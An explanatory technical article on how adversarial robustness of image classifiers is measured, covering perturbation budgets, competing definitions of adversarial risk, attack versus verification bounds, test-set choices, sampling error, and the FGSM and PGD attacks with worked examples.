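# How the construction of adversarial examples changes measured robustness and adversarial risk

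## Classifiers, perturbation budgets and measured robustness

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. For example, changing every pixel in a photograph of a cat by an amount too small to notice can make an image classifier label it a truck. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013, and it persists despite more than a decade of work on defences. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that one standard network labels 94.78% of unmodified test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker may shift every pixel value by about 3% of its range.

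To measure a classifier's robustness, an evaluator tries to construct adversarial examples for many inputs, or to prove that none exist, and counts the inputs for which this succeeds. The count depends on how the evaluator constructs the examples, so two competent evaluators can publish quite different error rates for the same model even if neither made a coding mistake.

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Here the input is usually an image, written as a list of pixel values. A neural network computes one score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. A last step called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so it doesn't change the prediction.

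The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. If a network gives a cat picture the logits 4.1 for cat, 3.3 for dog and −2 for truck, the margin is 0.8. The prediction is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. If the margin is zero, the true class ties with another class, and the evaluator needs a convention for whether to count the prediction as correct.

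### The budget and the allowed region

The starting input is the unmodified test input, and the perturbation is the change that someone adds to it. A norm measures the perturbation's size as a single number. Most of the literature uses one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

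The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same two changes differently. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of L∞ size 0.03 and L2 size 1.74. Switching just one value from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of size 1 in both norms. The first change is much smaller in L∞ but larger in L2, so a robustness figure means little unless its norm is stated. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no such norm perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

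The budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation the evaluator allows. All inputs within the budget of a starting input make up its allowed region. For images, the altered input must usually also be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) includes this restriction in its definition. An adversarial example is a point in the allowed region that the classifier gets wrong, though definitions differ on details such as whether the classifier must have classified the starting input correctly.

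A small perturbation budget can change a classifier's decision because small changes to many input values add up. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that an L∞ perturbation with budget ε can move a score that is a weighted sum of the input values by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 weights of size 0.01, a budget of 8/255 can move the score by 0.96, even though each pixel has little effect on its own. That is enough to overturn the margin of 0.8 in the cat picture if the margin behaves like such a sum.

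### An example with two inputs

A classifier small enough to check by hand will serve as an example. It has two classes and takes two numbers as input. Its score is the margin, so it predicts the true class when the score is positive. The score at the starting input is 0.8. A perturbation (a, b) adds a to the first number and b to the second, which changes the score by 3a + b. The budget is 0.25 in L∞, so a and b can each be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.25. There are no pixel limits, so the allowed region is the whole square.

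At the corner (−0.25, −0.25) the score is

0.8 + 3 × (−0.25) + (−0.25) = 0.8 − 0.75 − 0.25 = −0.2.

The score at that corner is negative, so the classifier is wrong there and an adversarial example exists. A single evaluation of the classifier at the corner is enough to prove this, however the corner was found.

### Adversarial risk and robust accuracy

One input tells little about a classifier. The quantity of interest is how often this happens across the inputs that the classifier might receive. Write f for the classifier, x for a starting input with true class y, drawn at random from a distribution D, and A(x) for the allowed region around x. The adversarial risk is

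R(f) = E over (x, y) from D of [ max over x′ in A(x) of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ].

The term in curly brackets is the 0-1 error, which is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its maximum over the region is 1 if any point there is misclassified, so the two-input example above contributes a 1. The expected value averages this maximum over starting inputs, so adversarial risk is the probability that a random starting input has at least one misclassified point in its allowed region. It can never be lower than the ordinary error rate, because a perturbation of zero is always within the budget. A region with one misclassified point in a billion counts as much as a region where every point is misclassified, so the share of perturbations that cause errors is a separate measurement.

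Robust accuracy is the empirical complement of adversarial risk, R(f). An evaluator attacks every input in a finite test set and reports the share that the classifier still labels correctly. This figure can differ from 1 − R(f) for two reasons. The first is sampling error. On 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The second is that the evaluator cannot try every point in the perturbation region around each input, and a larger test set does not solve this problem.

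### Why an attack bounds the risk from one side only

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, framed the problem in the way most later work assumes. Finding the maximum in the definition of adversarial risk is intractable for a network of realistic size, so evaluators use the point an attack returns instead. An attack is any procedure that takes a starting input and returns a point in that input's allowed region. Evaluators report the error rate on these points as a tractable substitute for the adversarial risk, which it can only match or underestimate on the same inputs.

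The argument goes input by input. If the attack returns a misclassified point, the region contains an error, and both the attack's count and the true count go up by one. If the attack returns a correctly classified point, its count stays where it is, while the true count may or may not go up, because an error could sit somewhere the attack did not look. So on no input does the attack's count exceed the true one. Averaging preserves the inequality:

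error rate under attack ≤ true adversarial error rate on the test set,

and, subtracting both sides from one,

measured robust accuracy ≥ true robust accuracy on the test set.

Every attack, however weak, gives a lower bound on risk and an upper bound on robust accuracy. In the two-input example, an evaluator whose search never came near the bottom-left corner would wrongly report the input as robust. Mu and Lim (2025) state in *Get Global Guarantees* that when an attack runs out of steps, the evaluator has learned nothing about whether an error exists. This is correct as a matter of proof, but perhaps a little strong, since a good search that finds no error should make an error seem somewhat less likely.

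The bound holds only if the returned point lies inside the allowed region and the classifier misclassifies it. The organisers of the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, programs that try to prove the absence of errors, had to tighten their rules for checking this. Earlier editions accepted points that exceeded the limits by a small tolerance. This effectively made the budget slightly larger, so one program could prove a region free of errors while another reported an error in it. Under the new procedure, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers check the input against the original limits with no tolerance and recompute the network's output in one fixed software environment.

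### How large the gap can be

Uesato and colleagues call the difference between a model's true risk and its measured risk the model's obscurity to the attack. To show that this difference can be large, they attacked other groups' published defences again. One of these, PixelDefend, uses a generative model to clean each image before classification. It kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 against the strongest attack from its original evaluation. The cleaning step makes the gradients that most attacks follow too small to use. A search that estimates gradients from random trial steps reduced accuracy to roughly 10%.

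A denoising network that had won a public competition on adversarial defence did worse still. Its accuracy under attack fell from 75% to 0% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a budget of 2/255. The original evaluators had built their adversarial examples against the undefended classifier and then passed them to the defended one. Uesato and colleagues instead ran an ordinary gradient attack on the denoiser and classifier together.

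One defence, a network trained on adversarial examples, held up. It scored 47% under a gradient attack, and the gradient attack failed while the gradient-free search succeeded on only 0.2% of images. This is some evidence that 47% was near the true figure, though the paper calls it far from conclusive. But Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that others quickly showed most defence papers to be incorrect.

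Re-attacking a model shows that the old robustness figure was too high, but it cannot show that the new one is right. Confirming the new figure requires an exact calculation, which Tjeng and colleagues carried out for some small networks. They translated the network and the allowed region into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each 0-1 variable records whether one unit is on or off. A solver then either finds a misclassified point in the region or proves that there is none.

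The table gives results for a small convolutional network trained separately for each budget on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. All figures are shares of the test set. The attack is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the image in a direction that raises a loss and then brings it back into the allowed region. The last column gives the best previously proved upper limit.

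| L∞ budget | Errors the attack found | True adversarial error | Earlier proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the attack missed 27 vulnerable ones at the smallest budget and 976 at the largest. It was most likely to miss an image whose nearest error lay close to the edge of the allowed region. The direction of the gap follows from the definitions, so it also applies to current models and stronger attacks, but its size should not be generalized from these tiny networks and a single attack from 2017.

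A gap between measured and true robustness can survive strong attacks if someone builds it in deliberately. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify, by a slight margin, points chosen in advance inside the allowed region, and to resist attack everywhere else. They then discarded every planted error that a stronger attack could still find, which left 206 errors that are known to exist but that the usual searches miss. Because the networks were made for this purpose, the count doesn't show how often ordinary training produces errors hidden in the same way.

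### Bounds from the other side

Proving that a region contains no error gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which an attack cannot provide. Exact verification is NP-hard, so the running time of every known method grows steeply in the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, caution against reading too much into this, because solvers for mixed-integer programs have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. Many verifiers still save time by computing a set that contains all the network's possible outputs but may also include impossible ones, so they fail to certify some inputs that are robust.

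A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both figures for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. For a network trained with verification in mind, the verifier certified 35.84% of test images, and the network classified 36.69% correctly under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks. Its true robust accuracy on that test set is therefore known to within a percentage point. The network's "teacher", trained only on adversarial examples, scored 41.99% under the same attacks, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and the paper reports the teacher's certified accuracy as about zero.

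The teacher has the better attack figure and the student the better certified figure, so the evidence does not establish which is more robust. For this reason, Mu and Lim warn against ranking models by attack results alone. The student's narrow bracket also came with lower accuracy on unmodified images, 53.69% compared with the teacher's 73.55%.

The term "robust accuracy" has no settled meaning, so it helps to check which figure a paper reports. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses it for the share of inputs that a verifier certifies, which is a lower bound on the true value. In most of the literature, and in what follows, it means the share that survives attack, which is an upper bound. Certification also depends on the verifier's software being correct. Zhou and colleagues used their planted errors to expose bugs in three leading verifiers, each of which had certified regions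 that contained a known error.

An evaluator makes the following decisions, roughly in this order. The first are what to count as an error and which inputs to start from. The evaluator then chooses whether to maximise a loss within a fixed budget or look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Next come which attacks to combine and how to tell whether they were strong enough, followed by how to settle ties and rounding and which adversarial example to keep when there are several. To measure how common errors are, not just whether one exists, the evaluator must also choose a probability distribution over perturbations and another over the inputs the system will receive in use.

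## What counts as an error and which inputs to test

Suppose an attack alters a picture of a cat and the network now predicts "dog". Whether this is an error depends on what the evaluator compares the new prediction with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three comparisons in the literature. Some papers use the network's prediction on the starting input, some use the true class of the starting input, and some use the true class of the altered input.

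Write c(x) for the true class of an input x. As before, f is the classifier and A(x) is the allowed region around x. Each comparison gives its own adversarial risk, which is a probability over randomly drawn starting inputs:

- **Prediction change:** Pr[ some x′ in A(x) has f(x′) ≠ f(x) ]
- **Corrupted instance:** Pr[ some x′ in A(x) has f(x′) ≠ c(x) ]
- **Error region:** Pr[ some x′ in A(x) has f(x′) ≠ c(x′) ]

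The risk R(f) defined earlier is the corrupted-instance risk, because it compares every prediction in the allowed region with the label of the starting input. The error region is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the error-region risk is the probability that the allowed region contains at least one of them.

The table applies the three definitions to single altered pictures, all of which started as pictures of a cat.

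| True class | Prediction | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays cat | cat, then dog | error | error | error |
| becomes dog | cat, then dog | error | error | no error |
| becomes dog | stays cat | no error | no error | error |
| stays cat | stays dog | no error | error | error |
| stays cat | dog, then cat | error | no error | no error |

The definitions agree when two conditions hold. If the classifier is right on every starting input, then f(x) = c(x), so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions are equivalent. If the true class is constant throughout every allowed region, then c(x′) = c(x), so the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are equivalent. An accurate image classifier tested with a small perturbation budget roughly meets both conditions.

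Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees a wrong answer on the altered input. A classifier identical to the true rule has zero error-region risk at every budget, but its risk under the other two definitions can be large because the true class changes somewhere within the budget.

Evaluators can seldom measure error-region risk because, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, nobody has labelled the altered inputs. Most evaluators therefore use the corrupted-instance definition and assume that altering an input does not change its label.

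### A case where the definitions diverge

Diochnos and colleagues studied how much the definitions can differ, using a problem in which the true class of every input is known. Each input is a string of n bits. The true rule is a monotone conjunction, which outputs 1 if every bit in a fixed list is 1 and outputs 0 otherwise. The classifier is also a monotone conjunction, but its list may be different. The size of a perturbation is the number of bits it flips.

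Write |f| and |c| for the lengths of the classifier's list and the true list. For uniformly random inputs, Diochnos and colleagues derived the average number of flips needed to cause an error:

- Under prediction change, it is exactly |f|/2 + 2^(−|f|).
- Under corrupted instance, it lies between |f|/4 and |f| + 1/2.
- Under error region, it lies between min(|f|, |c|)/16 and 1 + min(|f|, |c|), provided that the two lists differ. If they are the same, no number of flips is enough.

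The length of the true list therefore has little influence on the first two figures but can determine the third. The paper's experiments tested this with n = 100 and a simple learning algorithm called FIND-S, which starts with all 100 bits on its list and removes any bit that is 0 in a training example whose true answer is 1. It trained on 7,232 random examples, and the results are averages over 500 runs for each of 30 lengths of the true list.

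If the true list has 20 bits, about one in a million random examples has the answer 1. The training set almost never contains such an example, so FIND-S keeps all 100 bits. The learned rule answers 0 to almost every input and is almost always right. Its robustness is about 50 flips under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but about 10 under the error-region definition.

A single input illustrates the reason. A random string has about 50 zeros, and an attacker must flip all of them to make the learned rule output 1. But about 10 of those zeros are among the 20 bits that matter. Flipping just these changes the true answer to 1 while the learned rule still outputs 0, which is the case in the third row of the table above. The corrupted-instance definition does not count this as an error, so it makes the classifier look five times as robust as it is.

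With a second algorithm, which learned lists of at most eight bits, all three measures nearly agreed when the true list had 20 bits or more. So the size of the disagreement depends on the classifier as well as the problem. The factor of five does not carry over to images, where a small budget seldom changes what the picture shows. But the example shows that the corrupted-instance figure can be too high or too low once the budget is large enough to change the true label.

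### Do adversarial images keep their label?

The true class of an image is normally the class people see, so testing whether a perturbation changes it requires experiments with people. An early user study by Sharif and colleagues (2018) suggested that L∞ perturbations of 0.1 can change the class people see in CIFAR-10 images. That is about three times the usual budget of 8/255, so the study did not settle whether perturbations within the usual budget can also do so.

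In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255, then showed people the adversarial images that fooled it. They estimate that people score about 90% on AutoAttack images and attribute the remaining 10% to images that no longer fit their original label. If so, a network that classified images exactly as people do would score about 90% on this benchmark, and a network could score 100% only by giving some answers that people consider wrong.

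If the estimate applies to the whole attacked test set, as the comparison with the network's 74% implies, about 10 of the network's 26 failures per 100 images are in doubt. They may still be real failures, because the same allowed region may contain another point that still looks like the original class and that the network also gets wrong. The study was also small, and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so the 10% can't be assumed to hold for larger photographs.

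Whether adversarial examples fool people also depends on the network they were built against. Elsayed and colleagues (2018), cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, found that examples built against ordinary networks fooled people only when those people had little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that small L2 perturbations of ImageNet photographs can fool people, and do so more easily if the attacked network has had robustness training. The assumption that the label stays the same may therefore hold less often as classifiers get better. Evaluators comparing strong models should have people check a sample of the adversarial images.

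### Three ways to allow for label changes

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, change the definition of an error. They introduce a reference classifier g, such as human vision, and count an altered input x′ only if

f(x) = g(x), g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x).

An error counts as adversarial only if the classifier gives the same class as the reference on the starting input and, after the change, the reference still gives that class but the classifier gives a different one. Mistakes on the starting input therefore don't count as adversarial errors.

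This definition removes an apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suggala and colleagues prove that if g has the lowest possible ordinary error, then minimising ordinary risk plus any multiple of their adversarial risk gives a classifier that also has the lowest possible ordinary error. Without the condition g(x′) = g(x), the proof must also assume that some most-accurate classifier almost never changes its answer when an input is perturbed within the budget.

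They illustrated the assumption with points drawn from two squares separated by a gap of width 2. The majority class in each square had 70% of the labels, so no classifier could have an error below 30%. Training against L∞ perturbations with the usual definition left the error at 30% for budgets up to 1, which is half the gap. Larger budgets could raise the error because the allowed regions of the two squares overlapped.

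The drawback is that someone has to supply g. A search may evaluate thousands of candidate points for each image, and people cannot judge them all. Suggala and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network could stand in for the reference g when training a robust classifier. If an evaluator uses such a network to measure robustness, the result depends on which network they choose.

Recent evidence suggests that even a highly robust network would be a poor substitute for people's judgment. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures it was used to make. The design more or less forces the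 average across networks to be one half, because each answer matches exactly one of the two disagreeing networks.

The comparison is fairer for 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were not small perturbations of photographs, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often adversarial images change class. But the results are a reason not to use a robust network to decide whether an adversarial image has changed class.

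Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, avoid using the reference classifier by shrinking the allowed region. In their example, the point (1, 1) belongs to class A, the point (2, 1) belongs to class B, and the budget is an L2 distance of 1. Each point lies in the other's allowed region, so a classifier that labels both correctly counts as non-robust at both. They keep only the part of each region inside the starting input's Voronoi cell, which is the set of points closer to that input than to any other data point. The two regions then stop short of the halfway line between the points and no longer conflict.

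If the budget is less than half the smallest distance between any two data points, the restriction removes no inputs, so the measure equals the standard one. Kim and colleagues cite an argument that common budgets are already small enough to avoid the conflict between accuracy and robustness. This is consistent with Bartoldson and colleagues, because an altered image of a cat can look like a dog while remaining far from every dog photograph in the data set.

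The Voronoi measure is defined only for a fixed set of data points. Adding a near-duplicate of an image shrinks that image's region, even though the duplicate has the same label. As the budget grows, the measure also becomes a test of whether a classifier agrees with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives every input the label of the closest data point. Kim and colleagues prove that the nearest-neighbour classifier gets a perfect score on the data that define the cells, and that any other classifier with a perfect score agrees with it except on the cell boundaries. This is an odd ideal for images, since closeness in pixel values is a poor guide to what a picture shows.

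A third approach gives each input its own budget. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, measure the distance from an input to the nearest data point with a different label and set the radius to c times that distance, where c is a constant the evaluator chooses. If c is at most 1/2, the regions around inputs with different labels cannot overlap.

The motivating example has four points, with (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) in one class and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) in the other. The left-hand points are only 0.2 apart, so a uniform budget above 0.1 would make the regions around them overlap. With a budget of 0.1, a boundary can pass very close to (1, 0.9) without penalty, although the nearest point of the other class is 1.1 away. If each point's radius is instead a fraction c = 1/2 of its distance to the nearest point of the other class, the left-hand points keep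 a radius of 0.1 and the right-hand points get 0.55.

The adaptive radius depends on the sample. Collecting more data can only bring the nearest differently labelled point closer, and a single mislabelled image can shrink a radius to almost nothing. Results for two test sets therefore refer to different budgets, even if the evaluator uses the same c. Checking a whole ball is also hard. Chowdhury and Urner propose testing uniformly random points, but these will usually miss an error that occupies a tiny part of the ball. A directed attack within the same radius would be a better test.

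The corrupted-instance definition is still the most practical choice for published comparisons at small perturbation budgets, because anyone can compute it from the original labels. The alternatives become more attractive at large budgets, where the assumption that a perturbed input keeps its original label is least reliable.

### The same results with different denominators

Even after the evaluator has chosen a definition and an attack, the reported percentage depends on which inputs are in the denominator. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly before an attack and 600 correctly after it. The attack has then found errors on 300 inputs that the classifier originally labeled correctly. Suppose the evaluator also attacks the 100 initial errors and changes the prediction on 90 of them.

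| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted-instance risk | (100 + 300) / 1,000 | 40% |
| Attack success rate on correct inputs | 300 / 900 | 33.3% |
| Prediction-change risk | (300 + 90) / 1,000 | 39% |
| Risk as defined by Suggala and colleagues, if labels stay the same | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |

These are all measured lower bounds. The 100 initial errors count towards corrupted-instance risk without any attack, but they count towards prediction-change risk only if an attack changes the prediction, whether to another wrong class or to the correct one.

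The table omits error-region risk because it needs new labels. Suppose that people look at the 300 successful adversarial images and decide that 40 now show the class the network predicted. The other 260 are confirmed errors, as are the 100 starting inputs that the network already misclassified, so the risk is at least 36%. The 40 inputs remain undecided because their regions may contain other errors. The 600 inputs that survived the attack are also undecided, since the true class may have changed while the prediction stayed the same.

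A reader can convert between the two most common figures if the paper also gives ordinary accuracy. Write a for the accuracy on unmodified inputs and s for the attack success rate on the correct ones. Then

robust accuracy = a × (1 − s).

In the example, robust accuracy is 0.9 × (1 − 0.333) = 0.6. If a paper reports the success rate but not the clean accuracy *a*, readers can't calculate the robust accuracy.

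### Comparing models on correctly classified inputs

It makes sense to attack only inputs that the classifier gets right, because finding an existing error doesn't require an attack. But the resulting success rates can mislead when they are used to rank models. Suppose a second classifier gets 700 of the same 1,000 inputs right before the attack and 500 after it. Its attack success rate is 200/700, or 28.6%, which looks better than the first classifier's 33.3%, even though the first classifier gets more inputs right under attack (600).

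In the extreme case, a network ignores its input and always predicts "cat". No attack can change its answer, so its attack success rate and prediction-change risk are both zero. If "cat" is one of ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy is only 10%. Wang and colleagues object to the prediction-change definition for a similar reason, since it counts a network as robust even if it always makes the same incorrect prediction.

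Testing only correctly classified inputs leaves out differences in accuracy on unmodified images, which are large enough in real models to matter. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, with ordinary networks. Where the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture was known, the robust networks were less accurate on unmodified images by an average of 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points, depending on the data set and budget.

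Bunzel's comparison includes 38 networks for CIFAR-100, a dataset that resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Their average accuracy was 66.61% on unmodified images and 32.12% under AutoAttack. The corrupted-instance risk is thus about 68%, but nearly half of that consists of mistakes the networks make without an attack. Calculated from these averages, the attack's success rate on images the networks originally classified correctly is only 52%.

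The next table shows both kinds of figure for the four ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues used. All four were tested with AutoAttack on the same 1,000 images, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Network | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success on correct inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 40.6% |
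| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 33.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 23.7% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 21.8% |

The ranking here is the same either way, because the networks with higher ordinary accuracy also lose less under attack. But the success rates in the last column are computed on four different sets of images. ResNet-101's rate covers 710 images and Swin-L's covers 797, and the extra images are probably harder than average.

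Some evaluators keep only the inputs that every model classifies correctly, so that attack success rates refer to the same images. But this set depends on which models are compared. One weak model can remove much of the data, and adding a model later can change the results for all the earlier ones. The remaining images are also easier than the full test set, so robust accuracy on them will tend to be too high.

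### Fragile images and random samples

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the choice of starting images affects an attack's success. They kept the 19,025 ImageNet validation images, about 38% of the set, that seven networks all classified correctly. The networks ranged from AlexNet, from 2012, to two then-new vision transformers.

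The experiment tested transfer, in which an attacker builds an adversarial example against one network and tries it on another. For each image, the researchers ran three attacks against each of the seven networks and tested the results on the other six. This gave up to 42 transfers per image for each attack. Two of the attacks had an L∞ budget of 38/255.

They also tried changes that involve no search for errors: uniform noise, Gaussian noise and shifts of all pixel values by the same amount. At least one of these changed the prediction of at least one network on 9,615 images, roughly half of the set. Ozbulak and colleagues call these images fragile. The share is high partly because the limit on the size of the changes was almost five times the usual 8/255, they tried each kind of change several times, and an image counted as fragile if just one of the seven networks changed its prediction.

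Images were much easier to attack when the network had nearly chosen another class, as shown by a ratio close to 1 between its second-highest and highest softmax outputs. For examples built with projected gradient descent against the larger transformer and tested on AlexNet, the average transfer rate was 34.2% over all images. It was 1.7% for the tenth of images with the lowest ratios and 88.2% for the tenth with the highest. When the target was the smaller transformer instead of AlexNet, the rates for these two groups were 52.6% and 86.0%, so the strength of the effect depends on the networks.

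An evaluator who picks images by hand, or keeps only confident predictions, can therefore shift the result by tens of percentage points. Random sampling has a much smaller effect. Ozbulak and colleagues measured the transfer rate on 10,000 random samples, each of 1,000 images drawn from the 19,025. The lowest and highest rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points, and they warn that studies using different random samples could reach conflicting results.

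The 12.5-point gap overstates how much results would typically vary, because it separates the highest and lowest of 10,000 samples. For a rate near 48%, chance alone gives samples of 1,000 a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The highest and lowest of 10,000 such samples should each be nearly four standard deviations from the average, or about 12 points apart. Two research groups that each drew one sample would usually get rates less than 5 points apart.

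The researchers also tried removing the images with the highest and lowest ratios, which reduced the spread from 12.5 to 7.6 points. This makes results more repeatable but changes what the test measures. If a third of the images a system receives are fragile, a test without fragile images will give the wrong error rate. A larger random sample reduces the spread without this drawback, and publishing the list of images lets others repeat the test exactly.

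For a single result, the ordinary binomial formula is enough. With 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and a robust accuracy of 60%, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) = 0.0155,

or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is about 3 points, so it runs from 57% to 63%. With 10,000 inputs it would extend about 1 point each way. The interval covers sampling error only.

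It also assumes that the sample comes from the population of interest, which rules out images that the classifier saw in training. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) in which a CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 97% on its training images and 47% on test images. Testing that network on its training images would overstate its robust accuracy by 50 percentage points, and no sampling formula would reveal the error.

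To compare two models, a reader needs the result for each image as well as the two accuracy figures. In the table above, Swin-L classified 22 more images correctly under attack than ConvNeXt-L, a lead of 2.2 points. If the two networks had been tested on separate random samples of 1,000 images, that lead would be about one standard error and would mean little. They were tested on the same images, however, so the only images that matter are those that exactly one network classified correctly under attack. If there were 60 such images, split 41 to 19, the lead would be nearly three standard errors. If there were 300, split 161 to 139, it would be about 1.3, even though the accuracy figures would be the same.

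## Maximising a loss within a fixed budget

After choosing a definition of error and a set of starting inputs, an evaluator searches each allowed region for errors. The 0-1 error changes only at the decision boundary, so it can't be used to tell which direction leads there. Attacks therefore try to maximise a surrogate loss within the budget, using a smooth function that tends to rise as the classifier gets closer to a mistake.

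The usual surrogate is cross-entropy, which developers also use to train most classifiers. Write p_y for the softmax probability of the true class and z_i for the logit of class i. With natural logarithms, the loss is

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ e^(z_i).

Cross-entropy is near zero when the network is confident in the true class and grows without limit as p_y, the probability of that class, falls towards zero. With two classes and a margin of m, the loss equals log(1 + e^(−m)). The starting input in the two-input example has a score of 0.8, so its loss is 0.37.

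### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

Here L(x, y) is the loss at input x, and its gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. The sign function keeps only each entry's direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full budget. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation within the L∞ budget could raise it more. For an L2 budget, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs.

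In the two-input example, a perturbation (a, b) changes the score by 3a + b, and the loss rises when the score falls. The loss gradient at the starting input is (−0.93, −0.31), so its signs are (−1, −1). With a budget of 0.25, FGSM takes one step and returns the perturbation (−0.25, −0.25). This lowers the score to −0.2, so the input is misclassified, and raises the loss to 0.80.

With an L2 budget of 0.25, the step would go to about (−0.237, −0.079) and the score would be 0.009, so the prediction would not change. Because the score is linear, this is the lowest score possible within that budget, so no point within the budget is misclassified.

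Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient at the starting input may no longer be accurate by the end of the step. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, measured this on a small CIFAR-10 network. Its ReLU units pass on a signal only if it is positive, and its max-pooling units pass on only the largest signal in a group. An FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units on or off and changed which signal 20.6% of the max-pooling units passed on.

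A network can also learn to resist FGSM without becoming robust. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. At the end of training, it correctly classified 75.4% of unmodified test images and 94.2% of the FGSM images, so the attack was making the images easier to classify. An attack that took ten smaller steps reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

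### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues popularised in 2017, repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x_(k+1) = Π( x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y)) ).

The projection Π moves a point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget this just means clipping. Any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit, and any pixel below 0 or above 1 goes back to the valid range. (The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be a better name than "descent".)

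A common step size is ε/4, which is 0.0625 in the two-input example. Each step from the unmodified input lowers the score by 0.25, giving scores of 0.55, 0.30, 0.05 and −0.20. The error appears at the fourth step, and projection keeps any later step at the same corner. An evaluator who stopped after three steps would record the input as robust.

Most versions of PGD begin at a random point in the allowed region. The loss usually has many local peaks, and different starting points can lead to different peaks. Evaluators therefore often run the attack several times, with each restart beginning at a new random point, and count the input as an error if any run succeeds. A random start may also require more steps. The example above needs five steps instead of four when it starts from the perturbation (0.1, −0.2). An attack can cross the region from one side to the other only if its steps total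 at least 2ε, which takes eight steps of ε/4.

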